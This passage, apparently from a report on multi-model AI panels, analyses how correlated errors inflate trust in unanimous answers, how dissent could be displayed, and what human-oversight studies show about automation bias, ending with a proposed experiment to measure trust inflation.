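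Most users would accept the answer under either display, because they have no better one. The record matters more when they decide whether to check the answer. Suppose that looking up the right answer takes five minutes. If one unanimous answer in eleven is wrong, checking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would waste more than about 55 minutes. A user who sees only the count and assumes the models are independent would expect one wrong answer in 10,000, and would check only if a mistake would waste more than 50,000 minutes, or about five weeks.

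The record also helps keep users from discounting agreement too much. A user who reads only that the models are not independent might ignore their agreement and trust the answer no more than one from an average panel member, which was right 68% of the time. The 91% figure shows that agreement deserves more trust than that.

However, the figure applies only to questions like those in the test. Unanimous answers from Liu's four models were far more reliable in mathematics than on a broad test of knowledge. The display should therefore name the kind of question tested, in this case whether one sentence implies another.

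Even for one kind of question, the reliability of a unanimous answer can depend on which answer the models give. On the items that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong, about half of the wrong labels were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of items. A unanimous "contradiction" was therefore probably less reliable than the 91% average, and the other unanimous labels were probably more reliable.

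Small samples also make the rates uncertain. The true rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 94% for Kohli's 319 unanimous answers, and from about 58% to 89% for Liu's 26 or so unanimous answers to graduate-level science questions.

### How much dissent to expect

A product can also display dissent prominently: "8 of 9 models say these medicines do not interact. One says they may, for this reason." This requires only the models' original answers. Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping a minority warning about a serious risk visible even when the product presents a single combined answer.

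Showing dissent doesn't help when a panel is unanimous. A developer could instruct one model to object, but its objection would not be evidence that the others were wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenter eased the pressure to conform, but that wide disagreement confused people and made their reliance on the advice less appropriate.

Users can judge dissent better if they know how much of it is normal. Sasahara and colleagues call a panel split if at least two advisers are on each side, because one adviser's error can't explain such a division. For K independent advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of a split is

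1 − p^(K−1)(Kq + p) − q^(K−1)(Kp + q).

The formula subtracts from 1 the chance that at most one adviser is wrong and the chance that at most one is right. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, all of them are right on 12% of questions and exactly one is wrong on 27%. On the remaining 61%, at least two are right and at least two are wrong. The majority is still right on more than 99.999% of all questions, so a user who sees two or three of the 20 disagree could easily doubt an answer that is almost certainly right.

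Less accurate advisers split even more. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, they split on 95% of questions, and their majority is right on 94%. Sasahara and colleagues show that as the panel grows, splits eventually become more common than correct majorities, but only when advisers are less than 80% accurate.

The 80% boundary is where two probabilities shrink at the same rate as the panel grows. The chance that the panel is unanimous or has a single dissenter shrinks roughly like p^K, and the chance that the majority is wrong shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))^K. These rates are equal when p² = 4pq, which gives p = 4q, or p = 80%.

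The majority is often right even when the panel splits, so crossing this boundary doesn't mean the panel has failed. Users still shouldn't ignore a close vote, because in the panel of 14 the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote.

Sasahara and colleagues propose testing three displays. The first lists the individual answers, the second adds the vote margin and an estimate of confidence, and the third gives a combined answer with an estimate of confidence and access to the full panel. Each would also include a note on how much disagreement to expect, such as "With 20 models this accurate, at least two usually disagree with the rest."

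### When a panel disagrees too little

The same calculation can help a developer detect dependence. If a panel splits less often than independent advisers would, its members may be making the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall the "dissent deficit". To measure it, a developer estimates the advisers' accuracy on questions with known answers, calculates how often they would split if they were independent, and compares that with how often they do split.

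Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each 70% accurate. Independent advisers would split on 95% of questions. When the hidden scores that determined which advisers erred had a correlation of 0.2, the panel split on 82.5% of questions, as often as about 9.4 independent advisers would. At a correlation of 0.5, it split on 63%, as often as about 6.6 independent advisers would.

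A product shouldn't display these numbers as effective votes. A correlation of 0.5 between the hidden scores produces a correlation of about 0.32 between the errors. By the usual formula, 14 advisers with that error correlation are worth about 2.7 effective votes, not 6.6.

Differences in question difficulty can also make splits rarer. Suppose that 14 independent advisers are each right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but they split on only 73% of questions. This is a larger drop than the 0.2 correlation caused, even though these advisers are independent.

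Unequal accuracy can have the same effect in a small panel, where one weak adviser may often be the only dissenter. Sasahara and colleagues therefore recommend sorting questions by difficulty and using each adviser's own accuracy before treating a deficit as evidence of dependence.

A normal or high rate of splits does not prove independence either. In another of their examples, four advisers are all right on 50% of questions, split 2–2 on 40% and are all wrong on 10%. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.37, yet they split 2–2 more often than four independent advisers with the same accuracy, who would do so on 26% of questions.

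Still, the rate of splits could be useful for monitoring, because a company can count splits on its users' own questions without knowing the correct answers. If the rate falls after a model update, the company should test the panel again, although the models may have become more accurate.

### Agents that read one another's answers

Counting votes is harder to justify once the models have seen one another's answers. *The Star Chamber* describes a debate mode in which each model receives an anonymous summary of all the reviews after every round, and models regularly change position. A display for this mode could at least show the counts from before and after the discussion separately: "2 of 3 models reported this problem before the discussion, and 3 of 3 after it."

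Lee and Lee propose a stricter rule, a "cross-agent firewall", under which an agent could change its position only if it had outside evidence, not just because other agents disagreed. They also suggest keeping a short record of why each agent switched, so that a programmer could tell whether a model had found a failed software test or had only deferred to the other agents.

A drawback of the rule is that an agent can have good reason to change its answer without new evidence, for instance when another agent points out an arithmetic mistake. The rule also fails if several agents find the same false source. Lee and Lee's provenance cues would help with this by highlighting when agents reuse the same evidence.

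Their third proposal is to add friction. If the agents converge quickly or the user's confidence rises, the interface could ask the user to reflect or give a reason, or it could delay showing that the agents agree. Most products don't ask users how confident they are, so convergence is the more practical trigger.

In Kohli's results, a pause after every unanimous answer would have interrupted the user on 319 of 1,000 items, and only 29 of those answers were wrong. The majority was wrong on another 251 items, but at least one model disagreed on each of those, so the user already had a visible reason to check.

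The pauses would draw attention to errors that users might otherwise miss, but ten out of eleven would occur on correct answers. Lee and Lee accept that friction makes more work for users and suggest using more of it for high-stakes decisions. Their experiment didn't test any of these proposals.

### Keeping the figures up to date

A company needs questions with known answers to calculate effective votes or to record how often unanimous answers are correct. People often ask chatbots questions whose answers nobody has checked, so the company has to use substitutes, such as exam questions or past queries that experts have answered.

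The substitutes need to resemble what users ask, because correlation between models varies by task. Even within Kohli's main dataset, the nine models were worth 2.40 independent votes on items whose correct label was "neutral" and 1.85 on items whose correct label was "contradiction".

Long answers are harder to score than labels because two research reports can agree on some claims and differ on others. A product may use another language model to decide which claims match. That model can misread the reports or share their mistakes, so the company would also have to check how accurately the model matches claims.

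The figures go out of date when companies release new models. Replacing one model in a panel of three changes two of the three pairs, and the old record of unanimous answers no longer describes the panel.

If the company gives all its models the same test questions and keeps their answers, it can calculate the record of any panel, including one that a user has put together, without testing every combination. It only has to run each new model once. It also has to replace the questions from time to time, because newer models may have seen the answers in training.

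A useful display would include the date, the topic and the number of questions, for example, "In November 2026, these three models agreed on 240 medical questions and were right on 221 of them." If a company has no such record, it could display, "We have not measured how often these models make the same mistakes."

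## What disclosure does to people who oversee AI

No researchers appear to have published an experiment in which they told people how strongly several AI advisers' errors are correlated and then measured the effect on trust. Sasahara and colleagues proposed displays for panels of AI advisers but left tests with real users to future work. The evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have told people where a second opinion came from, how accurate one adviser is, or that AI makes mistakes. A product could disclose similar information about a panel.

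This information matters most to overseers, people who must accept, reject or correct what AI systems produce, often without knowing the right answer. Examples include a doctor who signs off an AI's reading of a scan and a programmer who approves AI-written code.

### Second opinions with a label

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 American crowd workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the verdict of an AI model that was right on 15 of the 20. Three of the four groups also saw another crowd worker's verdict on each review. Lu and colleagues chose these other workers so that their verdicts matched the AI's on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

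The table converts the coefficients of their statistical model into percentages for a typical participant and review. The last two columns describe the group whose second opinions agreed with the AI most often.

| | AI alone | Second opinion agrees | Second opinion disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 87% | 83% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 79% | 71% | 55% |

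Agreement did not make people follow the AI more often than when they saw its answer alone. Disagreement made them follow it much less often, whether or not it was right. They therefore copied fewer of its mistakes but rejected more of its correct answers, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

This seems to conflict with Tsuchiya and Baba's finding that a unanimous panel changed people's minds far more often than a single adviser did. But they counted only cases in which people's first answer differed from the advice, whereas Lu and colleagues showed the advice from the start. People in Lu's study already followed the AI about 85% of the time, so agreement could hardly raise that figure.

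Their second experiment, with 516 people, is the closest anyone has come to testing a lineage label. Some participants read that the second opinion came from another crowd worker, and others read that it came from another AI model trained with a different algorithm. In fact, all the second opinions came from crowd workers. The stated source did not significantly affect how much participants relied on the AI.

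That result is discouraging for labels but not decisive, because both descriptions implied a separate adviser. Nobody was told that the second opinion came from a near-copy of the first model, which would have been a reason to discount the agreement.

In a third experiment, 336 people saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Those who asked followed the AI's mistakes less often than comparable people who had no second opinions, and they did not reject more of its correct answers. This happened only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. The comparison is weaker than the others because people chose whether to ask.

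The median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review. Each review was 280 to 300 words long and would take most people over a minute to read. Most participants must have skimmed them, so the experiments are a poor guide to how careful readers use second opinions, though they may be a fair guide to how hurried overseers use them.

### Accuracy figures and warnings

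Telling people how accurate an adviser is can work well. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth in each. They then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch.

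The guesses came from GPT-4, which had identified the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. Bhattacharya and colleagues selected from these guesses to create advisers that were right on one, two or three out of five transcripts. Only some participants learned their adviser's accuracy.

Participants who did not know that their AI adviser was only 20% accurate relied on it so much that they did worse than they had on their own. Those who knew did not do worse. Disclosure made no difference when the adviser was 60% accurate, since it improved people's results whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how good they expected the AI to be, and concluded that people over-relied on the weak advisers because they expected too much of them.

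The 20% figure was easy to act on. Random guessing among three contestants is right 33% of the time, and participants could only keep their own guess or take the AI's, so their best response was to ignore the AI. Agreement within a correlated panel usually deserves some weight, but less than it seems to, and people may find it harder to discount advice by the right amount than to ignore it.

Warnings about error have had more modest effects. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students diagnosed an invented disease by judging which of two colours of cell was more common in pictures of tissue. An AI recommended the right diagnosis for 50 of 60 samples and the wrong one for the other ten, which all had 40% dark and 60% light cells. One group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third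 read no figure.

In the second half of the task, students who had read no figure misdiagnosed the 40/60 samples significantly more often than those who had read "20% wrong". Students who had read "80% correct" did not differ significantly from either group. The evidence for showing people an error rate instead of the equivalent accuracy rate is therefore weak.

The researchers then had the students diagnose 25 samples without the AI to see whether they had picked up its bias. The groups did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about AI errors and biases did make people less likely to carry the AI's mistakes over into their own work. But in a third, with 243 people, those who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than those who worked without the AI.

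These participants could have caught every mistake by looking at the picture. A warning will probably help less when overseers cannot check the answer as easily.

### How disclosure about a panel could fail

In the earlier example, three chatbots give a matching answer that is only 76% likely to be right, because they often share one answer. A user who knows nothing about the overlap might put that chance at 90%.

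A lineage label, such as "These three chatbots are versions of one model", should lower the user's confidence, but it doesn't show by how much. Neither does a general warning or an effective number of votes. Only the panel's past accuracy when unanimous gives the user the 76% figure directly.

Users may read a disclosure and ignore it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians saw an AI's diagnosis, its explanation and how certain it was. Their average trust in its diagnoses was 6.95 when it was highly certain and 6.96 when it was not. Their trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis. Across the two phases with AI support, it averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed.

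Other people do respond slightly to an AI's stated certainty. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI was more certain. Explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change their confidence. A short figure may therefore affect people's confidence more than a paragraph on why models share errors.

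People can also know how often an adviser errs and fail to apply that knowledge to the case in front of them. In Vicente and Matute's study, the students who had read no figure estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true 17%, yet they had followed the AI's wrong advice most often.

A warning can also make people discount agreement that deserves their trust. Liu's four models were almost never wrong when they all agreed on competition mathematics, so making users doubt those answers would do harm. The same warning would be justified for graduate science questions, where all four models gave the same wrong answer to six of 198. Liu judged four of those six to be genuine shared errors.

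In one of the four, every model gave the energy of a reaction per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. An overseer could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the units with the question, but not by counting how many models agreed. For errors like this, displaying the assumptions behind the answers would help more than adding another number.

### Professionals who use AI

Skilled professionals also seem to overlook shared evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, with or without an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was. The AI's estimate and the radiologist's assessment were based on the same image, so a misleading shadow could cause errors in both.

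The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. The estimates helped when the AI was confident and made diagnoses worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that this pattern fits radiologists who give the AI too little weight and treat its estimate as independent of their own reading. Treating overlapping readings as independent can make a diagnosis worse. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who made only that mistake would still gain something from the AI.

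A study of less specialised work reached a milder conclusion. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analysed 643 online workers who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with an AI. They also gave the AI too little weight, but the analysis showed that they did not completely ignore the overlap. However, the estimated overlap was close to zero in physics and moral reasoning, so there was little to ignore in those subjects.

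Both studies concern the overlap between one person and one AI, as does a trial by Koshy, Olson and colleagues in which 70 clinicians saw a summary of where their own diagnosis and an AI's agreed and differed. No trial appears to have shown clinicians several models' answers. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, one family doctor described using AI as "just like having another person in the room". A doctor who thinks of each model that way might treat three matching answers as the opinions of three colleagues, but that was one doctor's remark, and others in the study considered the AI less authoritative.

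When several models label data, their agreement may determine whether a person checks the labels at all. *Peerify* (2026) tested whether AI can verify claims made in peer reviews. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled two sets of 800 items, and a person decided only the items on which the models disagreed. In the first set, the person found that both models were wrong on 8% of these disputed items. The models agreed on 60% of the first set and 57% of the second. No person reviewed those labels, so it is unknown how often they were wrong.

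Having people check only the answers on which the AI systems disagree saves work, but no display can correct overseers' trust in answers they never see. The company also can't learn how reliable the unanimous answers are. Checking a small random sample of them would fix this. If a person checked 50 and found no mistakes, the error rate among unanimous answers would probably be below 6%.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) likewise directs experts to the items on which language models disagree, here to improve the instructions the models follow. But it then tests the models separately on 4,032 labels that experts had agreed on, which can reveal mistakes that all the models share.

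### Why overseers are a hard case

Overseers seldom learn whether the answers they approved were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. In the main set-up, participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. Depending on the group, the AI always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. Some participants saw the right answer after each conversation.

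With this feedback, the helpful AI persuaded people 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ reliably. People also relied heavily on the AI from the start, rather than gradually building trust, and became warier only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

An overseer without feedback may therefore keep whatever level of trust they started with, or judge models by how often they agree, as people did with human advisers. A past-accuracy figure could partly make up for the missing feedback, because it gives the overseer results that someone else has collected.

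Forecasters are in a better position, because they eventually find out what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for signs that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had absorbed the shared errors of language models after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. On 179 questions, the forecasters' predictions moved towards the models' predictions, but movement towards the true outcomes explained the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out a small one.

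In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A unanimous panel may have the same effect. Time pressure makes shared errors harder to catch, because an overseer with 200 items to review in a day will spend the time on those where the models disagree, and shared errors are among those where they agree. Stating a lower probability for unanimous answers would help only if the overseer also checked more of them.

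Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Companies must design these systems so that overseers can remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. This duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products, the trade body Leaseurope gives the date as 2 August 2028.

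Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision. Article 14 doesn't mention agreement among several models either, so a company might try to comply with a general reminder that AI can be wrong. In their third experiment, people who got such a reminder made more errors than they would have without the AI.

### An experiment that would measure trust inflation

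A direct test would show people the same unanimous advice from two kinds of panel. Each participant would see a yes/no question too obscure to answer unaided, along with the same answer from three AI advisers that are each right 70% of the time. For half of the participants, the advisers would err independently. For the other half, the advisers would share a single answer on half of all questions and err independently on the rest. The researchers would simulate the advisers, so they would know that a unanimous answer is 93% likely to be right when it comes from the first panel and 76% likely when it comes from the second.

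Within each half, one group would see only the three answers. Another would also see a lineage label, either "These advisers were built separately" or "These advisers are versions of one model". A third would see the panel's record, such as "When these advisers agreed before, they were right 76 times out of 100."

Everyone would state the probability that the answer is right. The researchers could then penalize them by the squared gap between that probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so that people would do best, on average, by stating what they really believe.

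If participants might know something about the questions, the researchers could also ask them for a probability before showing the advice. Three matching answers multiply the odds that the answer is right by 12.7 if the advisers are independent, and by 3.2 if they share answers half the time. Someone who started at 60% should end at 95% in the first case and 83% in the second, provided that their own mistakes are unrelated to the panel's.

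If a participant sees only the three answers from the correlated panel and says 90%, trust inflation is 14 percentage points, because the correct answer is 76%. If participants know that half of them have each kind of panel, but not which kind they have, the best possible answer is about 84%, halfway between 76% for the correlated panel and 93% for the other. About 8 of the 14 points therefore come from missing information, which disclosure could supply. The other 6 come from the participant's reasoning.

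The researchers could also let participants pay to check an answer, to see whether disclosure changes what they do as well as what they say. If a wrong answer costs €1 and checking costs 15 cents, this user will not check, because they think the expected loss from not checking is 10 cents when it is really 24 cents.

Testing both panels is essential. The table shows the average answers that different reactions to disclosure would produce, if people said 90% without it.

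| Reaction to disclosure | Correlated panel (76% warranted) | Independent panel (93% warranted) |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore it | 90% | 90% |
| People use it correctly | 76% | 93% |
| People distrust all agreement | 76% | 76% |

If researchers tested only the correlated panel, they could not tell the last two reactions apart and would count general distrust as a success. People who understand the label but don't use it would also give the same answers as people who ignore it. To separate these two groups, the researchers could ask participants afterwards whether versions of one model are more likely to share mistakes than models built separately.

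Each participant should see only one kind of panel, because comparing panels can itself make people notice the overlap. If the stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, each of the six groups would need about 250 people for a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference, or 1,500 in total.

The past-accuracy group could succeed by copying the number on the screen, so the lineage label is the harder test of whether people can reason about shared errors. The researchers could make the task more like an overseer's by imposing a ten-second limit and giving no feedback. They could then repeat it with clinicians or code reviewers and real models. With real models, the warranted probability would be less exact because it would have to be estimated from their record on similar questions.
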